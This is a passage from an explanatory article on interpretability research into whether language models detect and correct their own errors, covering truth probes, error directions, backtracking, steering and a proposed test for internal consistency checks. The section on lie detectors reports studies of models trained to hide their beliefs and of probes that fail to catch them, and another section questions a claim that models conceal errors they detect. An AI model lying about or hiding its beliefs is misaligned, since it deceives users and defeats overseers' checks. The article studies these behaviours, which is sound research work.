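When a model writes out an intermediate result, that result becomes a token and passes through every layer again. Suppose Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote "5 + 8 = 13" before judging Jane's apples. The 3, previously available only in the upper layers, would now be in the text, and the heads in layers 12 and 13 could compare it with the 6 in Jane's total. The model would then need to compare two written numbers instead of a written number and a calculated one, and the four models compared written numbers successfully for 59 to 99% of pairs. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't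 test this prediction because they asked for an immediate verdict.

Writing helps with recall in the same way. A model that has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" only has to answer a one-step question about Lennon's wife, and its early layers can look that up from his name. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to improve accuracy far more than back-patching would. Written reasoning also doesn't require anyone to choose the right pair of layers, because a token always enters at the first layer.

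Using a token has another advantage. *DiscoLoop* studied models that feed their own final vectors back into their first layers. After the first pass, researchers could often read the correct intermediate entity from the vector almost perfectly, but the vector didn't closely resemble the input vector the network normally receives for that entity's name. Early layers learn to process tokens' input vectors, so they may not use the same information as well in another form. Feeding back both the internal vector and the token's input vector gave near-perfect accuracy on the study's multi-step tasks.

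Writing out its working doesn't help a model if the working is wrong. If it copies "5 + 8 = 16" into that working, the consistency heads will find another matching 16. Writing out only one of the facts doesn't help either. If a model writes Lovelace's age but not her birth and death years, its early layers can read the age but have nothing in the text to compare it with. This may be one reason why asking a model to "check" its answer without recalculating it can achieve so little.

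A model may not have to write out its steps to get this benefit. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a method that keeps the reasoning in internal states did about as well on two-hop questions as writing the steps out. It beat other methods without written reasoning by more than 20% when the training data included the required facts, and by more than 7% in a second version of the test.

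### Running the same layers again

Looped models give early layers access to late results more directly, by passing the output of a stack of layers back through the same stack before producing any text. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their small transformer use the same weights as the bottom four, and ran the stack twice. The model then learned to answer all the types of two-hop question, including those it had always failed before. On the second run, the layers that had found the first fact could look up the second.

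In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested Ouro, a family of pretrained language models that run their layers four times for each token and can make a prediction after each loop. Each prompt listed which box each of four people had and which colour was in each box, then asked a question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" The model with 1.4 billion parameters ranked the right colour first 58% of the time after the first loop and 94% after the third. The model with 2.6 billion parameters improved from 65% to 99.5%. Both were nearly perfect after one loop when asked only which box Bob had or which colour was in a named box, so the extra loops mainly helped them combine the two facts.

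To find out what had changed, Mu and Wang examined the attention heads' queries. A query is the vector that a head computes at the current position to determine which earlier positions it attends to. Mu and Wang copied the queries at the end of the prompt from the third loop into the first, leaving everything at earlier positions unchanged. This corrected 90% of the first-loop errors that the third loop had fixed in the smaller model, and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about what guessing would achieve.

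The late queries seem to have worked partly by directing the model to a particular box. Mu and Wang put queries from one prompt into another in which Bob had a different box and the boxes held different colours. The models most often answered with the colour that the second prompt gave for the box Bob had in the first (45% of cases for the smaller model and 48% for the larger). They gave the first prompt's answer in 13% and 8% of cases. So the queries led the models to use the intermediate result, Bob's box, more often than to copy the final answer. In about another third of cases, the larger model gave the second prompt's colour from the line where the first prompt had its answer, so its queries may partly have pointed to a position in the prompt.

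Each loop adds computation, so Ouro's improvement doesn't prove that looping is better than having more layers. Mu and Wang found little benefit from moving queries between layers in two ordinary transformers, but the distances were much shorter than in Ouro, so the comparison wasn't equal. The facts were also in the prompt. On more natural questions, the transplanted queries helped the larger Ouro model less and the smaller one not at all. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, similarly found that extra loops helped much more on reasoning tests than on tests that mainly require knowledge.

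None of these studies tested a looped model on "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". On a second pass, the heads that compare digits could have access to the sum from the first pass, so the architecture removes the obstacle that Bertolazzi and colleagues identified. The heads would still have to learn to compare the written number with that sum, and training mostly on text with correct sums might do little to teach them this.

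## Does an internal error signal change what the model says?

Having two conflicting facts available before it answers helps a model only if it acts on the conflict. Researchers have found error signals in many models. They first looked for something more general, a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones.

### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to detect false statements from a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark averaged the activations over true statements, did the same for false ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the truth direction. They found that this simpler method worked at least as well as a trained linear probe.

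Both methods need statements labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already found a method that doesn't need labels. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". They ran the model on both versions and recorded the activations at the last token. To stop a probe from just detecting the words "Yes" and "No", they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

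They then trained a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement was true. If $x^+$ is the "Yes" version and $x^-$ the "No" version, the probe minimises

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+), p(x^-)\big)^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that won't commit itself. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" version 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the second is 0.2², or 0.04, so the loss is 0.05.

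The loss needs both terms because a probe could minimize either one alone by giving every statement the same score. A score of 0.5 makes the first term 0 but the second 0.25, and a score of 0 makes the second term 0 but the first 1.

Burns and colleagues called this method contrast-consistent search. Across five models and ten datasets, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so the method can't determine which end of the direction means "true". The researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

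The researchers tried to mislead UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations still contained information about the right answer that its output no longer reflected.

The researchers impose the consistency themselves, so the method isn't evidence of checking, despite its name. The model processes the "Yes" version and the "No" version in separate runs, so no part of the network has access to both. Only the formula that trains the probe compares them. Even a probe with a loss of zero would show only that the activations contain a direction with opposite values for opposite answers, not that the network uses that direction.

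### Where truth probes fail

A probe could satisfy the same formula by detecting whether most people would agree with a statement instead of whether it is true, because agreement distinguishes a statement from its negation almost as well as truth does.

Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) argued that such methods were unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. It also tested the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues. A shorter account of the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, reports that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Negation was one problem, as a probe that had learned to recognise sentences like "Rome is in Italy" as true could do badly on sentences like "Rome is not in France".

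Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in 2024 that truth occupies a small subspace, with additional structure for negation, instead of a single direction. This could mislead a probe. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. A second number matches the first on ordinary sentences but has the opposite sign on negated ones. Both numbers work equally well on ordinary sentences, so a probe trained only on those might add them, scoring true sentences at 2 and false ones at −2. On negated sentences the numbers would cancel and every score would be 0, even though the first number would still distinguish true sentences from false ones.

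This answers the objection about negation, but later studies found other failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the resulting answers. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating a character's right answers from its wrong ones. It isn't obvious what a truth probe *should* read in this case, since a falsehood may be what the character would say.

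In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide their beliefs, after verifying those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors using activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs appeared in that reasoning.

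These studies are about lies, which differ from ordinary mistakes because a lying model has the right answer but gives another. They still give reason for caution when using truth probes to study mistakes, because a probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth in one setting.

### One signal or many?

A component in the network, like a researcher's probe, can miss errors if the signal isn't general. If errors about geography and biology appear in unrelated directions, a later component that reads one direction won't respond to the other.

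In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models right and wrong answers to read, mostly from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Linear probes distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

The signal turned out to be simple. The probes worked best with only two to eight dimensions of the activation, and a much cruder method did about as well. In those few dimensions, the researchers found the average position $\mu_c$ of the correct answers and the average position $\mu_i$ of the incorrect ones, then scored a new answer $x$ by its distance from each:

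$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert} + e^{-\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert}}$$

An answer 1 unit from the correct average and 2 units from the incorrect one would score 0.73.

A probe trained on TruthfulQA was close to useless on other datasets. Its average AUROC on three of them, which covered science questions, common sense and claim verification, ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, it fell to between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probe ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, which shows that the activations contained a signal there too, but its direction was about 85 degrees from the TruthfulQA probe's, so the two were nearly unrelated.

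In the five models trained to follow instructions, training a probe on several datasets together raised its AUROC on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91. In the three GPT-2 models, the AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. Those models were also the smallest, so the difference could come from instruction training, size or both. The larger models, at least, have some direction shared across datasets that a later component could read.

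### Steering along the correctness direction

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. They added it to the activations of Qwen2-7B while the model answered 617 questions that they hadn't used to find the direction. Pushing the activations towards "incorrect" raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, and pushing them towards "correct" lowered it to 52%, a difference of 9.1 percentage points between the two. Adding a random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

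The paper's abstract presents the 9.1-point swing as a result for six models, but it comes only from Qwen2-7B. Across the six models, the swing ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. In Qwen2-7B, more than half of the swing came from making the model worse. Compared with leaving the model alone, the best setting prevented about 25 errors in 617 questions, and more than 300 errors remained.

The direction therefore affects the output somewhat. That doesn't mean the model normally uses it to reject wrong answers, because the researchers pushed every answer the same way, whatever the model was about to write. A vector that made Qwen2-7B generally less likely to repeat popular beliefs would reduce errors on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is usually wrong, without detecting any particular error.

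Cho and colleagues also erased the direction, after which their probes could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They describe this as evidence that the direction is necessary, but it shows only that the direction is necessary for the probes. The test didn't measure the model's answers, so it can't show that the model depends on the direction too.

On ordinary questions, Qwen2-7B judged whether an answer was true almost as well as a method based on its activations (0.93 to 0.95, against 0.91 to 0.97). On TruthfulQA, the verdicts of the four models compared were close to guessing, at 0.44 to 0.64, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. So a model's output can reflect the same information as its activations when someone asks for a verdict, but it seems not to for misconceptions the model has learned. Part of the probes' advantage may come from something peculiar to TruthfulQA,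 since they transfer poorly from it to other datasets. The researchers ruled out answer length and exact wording as explanations.

### Predicting wrong reasoning without fixing it

An error signal would be most useful while a model is still working on a problem. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for one while models wrote out solutions to maths problems. They trained linear probes to predict whether a solution would end in the wrong answer.

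For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read only the activation from the first step of the solution reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that read the words of that step. The model expressed nearly as much confidence in wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as in right ones (4.87). Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

That is a strong interpretation of a prediction made at the first step, when the model may not have made any error yet. The activation at that point also encodes the question, which the text classifier didn't see, so the probe might partly recognise hard problems. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. On 18 such problems, the 3-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the right ones. In the 14-billion-parameter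 model, however, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.45. The figure of 0.787 also comes from only 89 solutions, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84.

Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to improve the answers. The table shows the accuracy before and after each one, with two versions of the third method, in which they asked the model to revise its solutions.

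| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the error direction from the activations | 53% → 55% | 60% → 61% |
| Write 12 solutions and keep the one with the lowest error score | 60% → 62% | 70% → 70% |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Ask it to revise only the solutions known to be wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Replace activations with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

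None of these helped much. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of problems in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Choosing the most common answer was right for 75% of problems in both models, well ahead of the probe.

A variant of the last test gave one possible exception. When the researchers subtracted the error direction instead of copying in other activations, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. All of that model's percentages in this test are close to multiples of one fifteenth, so the gain may be only two problems out of 15.

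Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. The comparison is reasonable, but some of the tests don't show whether the model itself uses the signal. Choosing among finished solutions tests whether the researchers can use it. Copying activations from one solution into another could fail even if the model does use the signal, because the copied activations may not fit the text around them. When the researchers blended the two sets of activations equally, the smaller model's accuracy fell to zero and its output became incoherent.

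The best evidence is in the first row of the table. When the researchers ablated the error direction, the models' accuracy rose by one or two points. It should have fallen if the models had been using that direction to catch errors. They might have had the same information in other directions, but there is no sign here that they relied on this one.

### Heads that confirm a solution

In some cases, researchers have found an internal signal that determines what a model writes next. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied one in CountDown, a game where the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40.

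The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on this game by rewarding correct solutions in the required format. The model learned to write out a series of attempts and label each one as right or wrong. For example, it might write that 40 − 14 + 20 is 46 and add "(not 28)", then write that 40 × 14 / 20 is 28 and add "(this works)". Because the model labeled its attempts so regularly, the researchers could examine the activations just before each verdict. Linear probes distinguished right attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy in most layers, and adding the probe's direction to the activations could change the verdict.

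To find out where the verdict comes from, Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended to the target number in the prompt when the model had reached it, and found 33 among the model's 576. They then calculated which ones most strongly activated a set of MLP neurons associated with words like "success". Disabling just three heads, all in layer 17, stopped the model from recognising a correct solution in nearly all of 300 test cases, and it carried on trying combinations. Disabling the MLP neurons alone made the model less certain, but it still usually wrote "this works".

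This has all the parts of a check, since the model has access to both the number it has just calculated and the target, its activity depends on whether they match, and the result changes what it writes. But like the consistency heads in small arithmetic models, these heads compare numbers that are already in the text. Lee and colleagues expect verifying an answer against general knowledge to involve similar internal directions, but they didn't test that. They also don't claim to have found the whole circuit, since turning off other small sets of heads could disable verification too.

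Training seems to have concentrated an existing ability. When the researchers gave the original Qwen model five worked examples of the game, disabling its 33 corresponding heads also disrupted verification, but disabling the three heads alone was less effective. In a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, they had to disable 351 heads, and even then the model often recovered. It would label a correct solution as wrong, then write "Wait" and accept it.

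### Learning to say "wait"

That recovery is an example of backtracking. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long solutions before answering, often stop partway through to reconsider or try another approach. If backtracking depends on an internal error signal, training must have either created the signal or taught the model to act on one it already had.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found evidence for the second possibility. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, and Llama 3.1 8B, the base model it came from, on the same written solutions. For each model, they averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked, then subtracted the general average to get a steering vector.

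The two vectors were similar. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write words like "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding them to the base model didn't. The base model therefore already had the direction, but only the reasoning model responded to it by backtracking. The vector didn't directly raise the score for "wait", so it must have worked through later parts of the network.

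It is less clear whether the direction has anything to do with errors. In one example from the paper, the model is working out how an ant can cross a cube along its edges, and it writes "wait, another approach" without having made a mistake. The direction was also present throughout much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often. Ward and colleagues think the direction is one of several that trigger backtracking, and they studied only one reasoning model. Their result shows how training can connect an existing signal to a new behaviour, but that signal could represent something other than an error, such as having taken an approach as far as it will go.

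### Recovering from a planted mistake

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models recover from errors. The researchers inserted a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning on a maths problem and let the model continue.

On school maths problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected the mistake less than 6% of the time. But in 55 to 78% of cases, they reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer. In one example, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the final answer was $18, which was correct. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected more of the mistakes, 43% on these problems and 82% on harder ones.

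Phan and colleagues call this a hidden ability to critique. A simpler explanation is that the model recalculates the answer when it writes the final solution. If it adds 3 and 4 again and gets 7, its answer will be right even if it never detects the mistaken 6 in the reasoning. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning. It still reached the right answer in some cases. But the model could still have redone the sum, because reasoning that contains "3 + 4 = 6" includes the 3 and the 4.

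Researchers computed a "critique vector" by taking the average difference between activations in final answers after faulty reasoning and after sound reasoning. Translated into words, the vector corresponded to "Nope", "wrongly" and "Wait". Without intervention, Qwen3-4B recovered from 77% of planted mistakes. Adding the vector raised that share to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered the share to just over 50%. Adding the vector also improved error detection by about 5 points when the task was to find the wrong step in someone else's solution.

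This is better causal evidence than most truth probes provide, because the effect works in both directions and the outcome is recovery from a specific error. The effect may still come from a general tendency to reconsider, because adding the vector sometimes made models reject correct solutions, and adding the word "Wait" to the text also helped them recover. On maths problems with no planted mistake, the gains were mostly small, and the 8-billion-parameter R1 model didn't improve on any of the four tests.

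Models were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues reported a recovery rate of 1.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model on school maths and below 1% in every other case. These are shares of all the problems, most of which the models solved without any mistake. The 8-billion model's reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of problems, so it recovered from about 11% of its own errors, which is still far below the rate for planted ones.

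*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors into written reasoning and finds that models corrected them in 27% of cases as they continued, without being asked to look for mistakes. But a planted error is easier to correct than a natural one, because the model would usually have got that step right by itself and so has the knowledge to fix it.

### Recovering from steering

Researchers can also disturb a model continuously and see whether it corrects itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain something while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions while asking it how to calculate probabilities. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability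 fairly well, even though the steering continued.

With steering, Llama restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. No restarts occurred in 7,892 responses without steering, so the restarts weren't just normal behavior.

To look for an internal cause, McKenzie and colleagues compared Llama's activity on matching and mismatched question-answer pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable features, and found 26 features that distinguished the two. Switching these features off lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off similar features chosen at random didn't reduce successful recoveries. The original 26 features were also more than four times as active while Llama was off topic as in responses with no restart.

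These features seem to affect whether the model restarts, although about three quarters of the restarts happened without them. They might respond to the interference in Llama's activations, or just to the text it has already written, which doesn't answer the question. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers gave the off-topic text to an unsteered copy of Llama as the beginning of its own response. In this comparison, the unsteered copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and the steered model in 2 to 3%. When they restarted, the unsteered copy succeeded about 95% of the time, and the steered model only about half the time.

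So the text was enough to cause a restart, and the steering hindered it. The model processed its own output from the first layer upwards and detected that it didn't fit the question. This is still a kind of self-correction, but the mistake had to appear in the output first.

Llama's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. While the steering was still active, its continuation scored 8.7 for relevance with no text before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction helped Llama stay on topic more than ordinary relevant text did. Phrases like "I made a mistake" may make it clearer to the model what to avoid, or correcting itself may activate other mechanisms, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

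### Why some signals have an effect

One difference between these cases is whether the model was asked to judge its own output. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's activity after an answer can contain the information it needs to judge that answer, but they had asked it to do so. In an Anthropic study of honesty, asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an AUROC of 0.82, and the best method tested reached only 0.88. Even a general instruction can help. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%.

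Asking a model to correct itself can make it act on an error signal, but can't give it an ability it lacks. The instruction made Llama try to correct itself more often, but about half of its attempts improved the response with or without the instruction. Yuan and colleagues found a similar limitation when they asked for revisions of only the wrong solutions, which gained just one point.

Training to backtrack has similar effects. Ward and colleagues' base model had a direction for backtracking in its activations but responded to it only after reasoning training. McKenzie and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on responses that go off topic and then correct themselves. The model restarted more often afterwards, but the share of restarts that led to a better answer stayed the same. It may have learned to write corrections without getting better at detecting errors. Yuan and colleagues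 could still predict wrong answers from the activations of a DeepSeek-R1 model with an AUROC of 0.852, so reasoning training doesn't ensure that a model acts on the error information a probe can find in its activations.

The kind of error probably matters most. In CountDown, the target is in the prompt and the result is in the model's own text. An off-topic answer about body positions appears a few lines below a question about probability. A planted "3 + 4 = 6" contains the numbers needed to correct it, and the model can add them. In all three cases, the evidence against the mistake is in the text, available to every layer, and the model is capable of doing better. Neither may be true when a model makes its own mistake on a hard problem. The weakness that produced the wrong step is still there when the model reviews it, and the text may contain nothing that contradicts the step.

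This would also explain why an error signal can predict a mistake without helping to correct it. A model's activations could encode that it lacks the relevant knowledge or has guessed, which helps predict a wrong answer but doesn't identify the right one. If a model has written only that Ada Lovelace lived to 46, a vague internal signal of doubt might make it hedge, but it wouldn't lead the model to the correct age, 36.

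## What experiment would show that a check takes place

To establish that a model checks its facts against each other, an experiment would have to show that some component has access to two facts, responds to whether they agree, and changes the output as a result. Researchers could test for this with existing methods. The following test is an illustration, not a published protocol.

### Four versions of one sentence

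The experiment could start with the sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815, died in 1852 and lived to 36". Changing the death year to 1862, the age to 46, or both gives three more versions. The original is consistent, and so is the version with both changes, because someone born in 1815 who died in 1862 could have lived to 46. The two versions with only one change are inconsistent. If 1852 and 36 count as value 1, and 1862 and 46 as value 2, the death year and the age agree whenever their values are equal.

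Researchers could make these changes by patching in activations from the other versions, but the activations for the age should come from an early layer. In later layers, attention heads may already have brought the death year to that position, so the patch could carry over the result of a comparison made in the other run.

They would then measure a component in a later layer, for example how strongly an attention head attends from the age to the year. If $R(a,b)$ is the component's response when the year has value $a$ and the age has value $b$, the test calculates

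$$D = [R(1,1) + R(2,2)] - [R(1,2) + R(2,1)]$$

Suppose the component's response is 5 for the original sentence, 4 when only the year changes, 2 when only the age changes, and 1 when both change. Changing the year always lowers the response by 1, and changing the age always lowers it by 3. The component is therefore adding two separate contributions, and $D$ is (5 + 1) − (4 + 2) = 0. It might only be responding less to higher ages, which could produce a misleading probe result but cancels out in $D$.

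A component that responds with 4 when the facts agree and 1 when they don't has a $D$ of 8 − 2 = 6. An experiment that only changed both facts together, swapping one consistent biography for another, would make this component look irrelevant, because it responds with 4 to both. The response of the component that adds would drop from 5 to 1, so that component would look much more important.

Some common search methods could miss a check for a similar reason. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a component that becomes active only when two inputs are both present. If both are missing, restoring only one has no effect, so a search that restores one at a time finds neither. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that a map of separate contributions can't represent an effect that appears only when two components change together, and that rescaling the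 map doesn't help.

### Ruling out other explanations

A positive $D$ doesn't prove that a component compares the facts. The table adds two components that give a positive result without doing so.

| Death year and age | Adds | Compares | Adds, but stays silent up to 3 | Recognises only 1852 with 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1852, 36 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1862, 46 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1852, 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
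| 1862, 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $D$ | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The third component adds the same contributions as the first but outputs only the amount by which their sum exceeds 3. This threshold is enough to make $D$ positive, and real networks contain many such thresholds.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same four-way calculation for a different purpose. They measure how far the effect of patching one component depends on the rest of the network, and prove that this interaction equals

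$$\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the response to those changes. If the response has no curvature, the interaction is zero. They also tested 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from hand-written programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero everywhere. An interaction can appear in such a network only if an operation combines the patched output with something else that has changed, for example by comparing two counts. Trained language models have curvature throughout, so the test needs several controls.

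The experiment should use more years and ages. Adding 1872 and 56 gives nine combinations, and the year and age agree in three of them. A component that compares the facts should respond strongly to all three, while one that has memorised a single pair should respond to only one. Both years in the table end in 2 and both ages end in 6, so a component that compared only final digits would respond identically to all four sentences. Some of the added years and ages should therefore end in other digits. The people should be invented, because "1852" and "36" occur together in real biographies of Lovelace.

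Researchers should also take their measurements before the model computes probabilities. If the additive responses of 5, 1, 2 and 4 were differences between two words' logits, and only those two words were possible, the first word's probabilities would be 0.99, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98. The conversion to probabilities alone would change $D$ from 0 to −0.14.

Finally, the test needs a control task in which the model combines the same numbers without having to compare them, such as adding the age to the last two digits of the year. If $D$ is just as large on this task, it probably reflects how the component processes numbers in general.

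In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) separated a comparison from the items being compared. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation. The right answer was "true" for A, A, B, B and "false" for A, B, C, C. They found a part of the first layer that encoded whether the objects in each pair were the same. When they swapped it between inputs, the output changed as predicted in up to 100% of cases. The network had encoded the relation itself, because trying to break the encoding for the first pair down into the identity of its first object predicted the output only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

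A BERT model gave a different result when it had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" versus "car". Part of its activations seemed to encode whether the first word implied the second, but Geiger and colleagues could split that part into separate encodings of the two words with 97 to 98% accuracy. The model hadn't yet compared the words there. If the two encodings add, $D$ would be zero along any direction in that part of the activations.

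### Removing the component

A component that passes these tests has access to both facts and responds to whether they agree. To find out whether it also changes the output, researchers would ablate it and let the model write the ages itself. If the component was part of a check, the model should then contradict itself more often.

The experiment should also measure errors other than contradictions. Suppose that removing the component raises the share of contradictory biographies from 4% to 12%, while the model still answers questions about single facts as well as before. That would be good evidence of a check. If the model also started getting capitals and chemical symbols wrong, the component would probably be useful for many tasks. Researchers should also remove the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type, as Li and Subramani did, to measure how much damage any removal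 of that size would cause.

If contradictions don't become more frequent, a backup may be hiding the effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this problem in a well-known circuit that chooses which of two people's names should complete a sentence. Removing the circuit's three main heads changed the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well, eleven heads in all, changed it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the changes from removing each head alone.

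Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered the margin by 3.68, but removing only the 26 heads in the same circuit lowered it by 4.75. Without the circuit, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name. So a rise in contradictions after an ablation could come from what the rest of the network does rather than from the loss of a check.

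Of the known components, the consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in small arithmetic models come closest to passing both stages, but they compare numbers that are already in the text.

### When the model recalls both facts

If a user asks only how old Lovelace was when she died, researchers would have to change the death year the model recalls without changing the question. They might do this by editing the vector at her name, much as Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China. But the edit could also change the age the model is about to give, either because the model calculates the age from the year or because it reads both from the same encoding. The two inconsistent combinations would then never occur, and researchers could not calculate $D$.

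That result would be useful in itself, because it would show that the answers agree without any check. To test for a check, researchers would need a second patch that keeps the candidate age at 36 while the recalled death year is 1862. They could then search only the layers after the candidate age forms for a component that responds to the mismatch.

### What would falsify the claim

How much would a positive result prove? Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a general standard for claims about what happens inside a model. Researchers should repeat each intervention in a matched form that lacks the information they are interested in, and count only the difference:

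$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the real intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the matched one.

Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to models explaining their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they attributed their answer to the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. The experiments tested whether the models nevertheless used the expert's opinion internally when they explained their answers.

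The activations certainly contained the expert's opinion, since a linear method explained about 95% of the variation in how they changed when the expert endorsed a different option. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the direction this method had found affected the explanation, but only 0.28% as much as changing the expert's opinion in the text. This effect was larger than that of removing a random direction, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the expert had endorsed. Even an intervention based on a probe can therefore seem to confirm that a model uses information that it barely uses.

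Patching had the same problem. Inserting activations from the answer into the explanation shifted the measured output by 0.194, but inserting activations from a run in which the expert had endorsed a different option shifted it by 0.189. A fourth model met the standard on one measure, but the edit was roughly three times as large as the first control's and twelve times as large as the second's, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh also argues that a failed test supports only the conclusion "not established", because the model might use the information in a way the test didn't cover.

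The agreement test would fix an acknowledged limitation of this study. The model always had to explain the same answer, so changing the expert's opinion changed both which option the expert endorsed and whether the expert agreed with the answer. The experiment therefore covered only two of the four combinations of endorsement and agreement. Repeating it with the other option as the answer would supply the missing two and separate the effects.

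### Pathways that normally do nothing

Patching can also change an answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three units. The first unit copies the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0 in normal use. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. Suppose the output is the third unit plus twice the second. An input of 1 then gives unit values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3.

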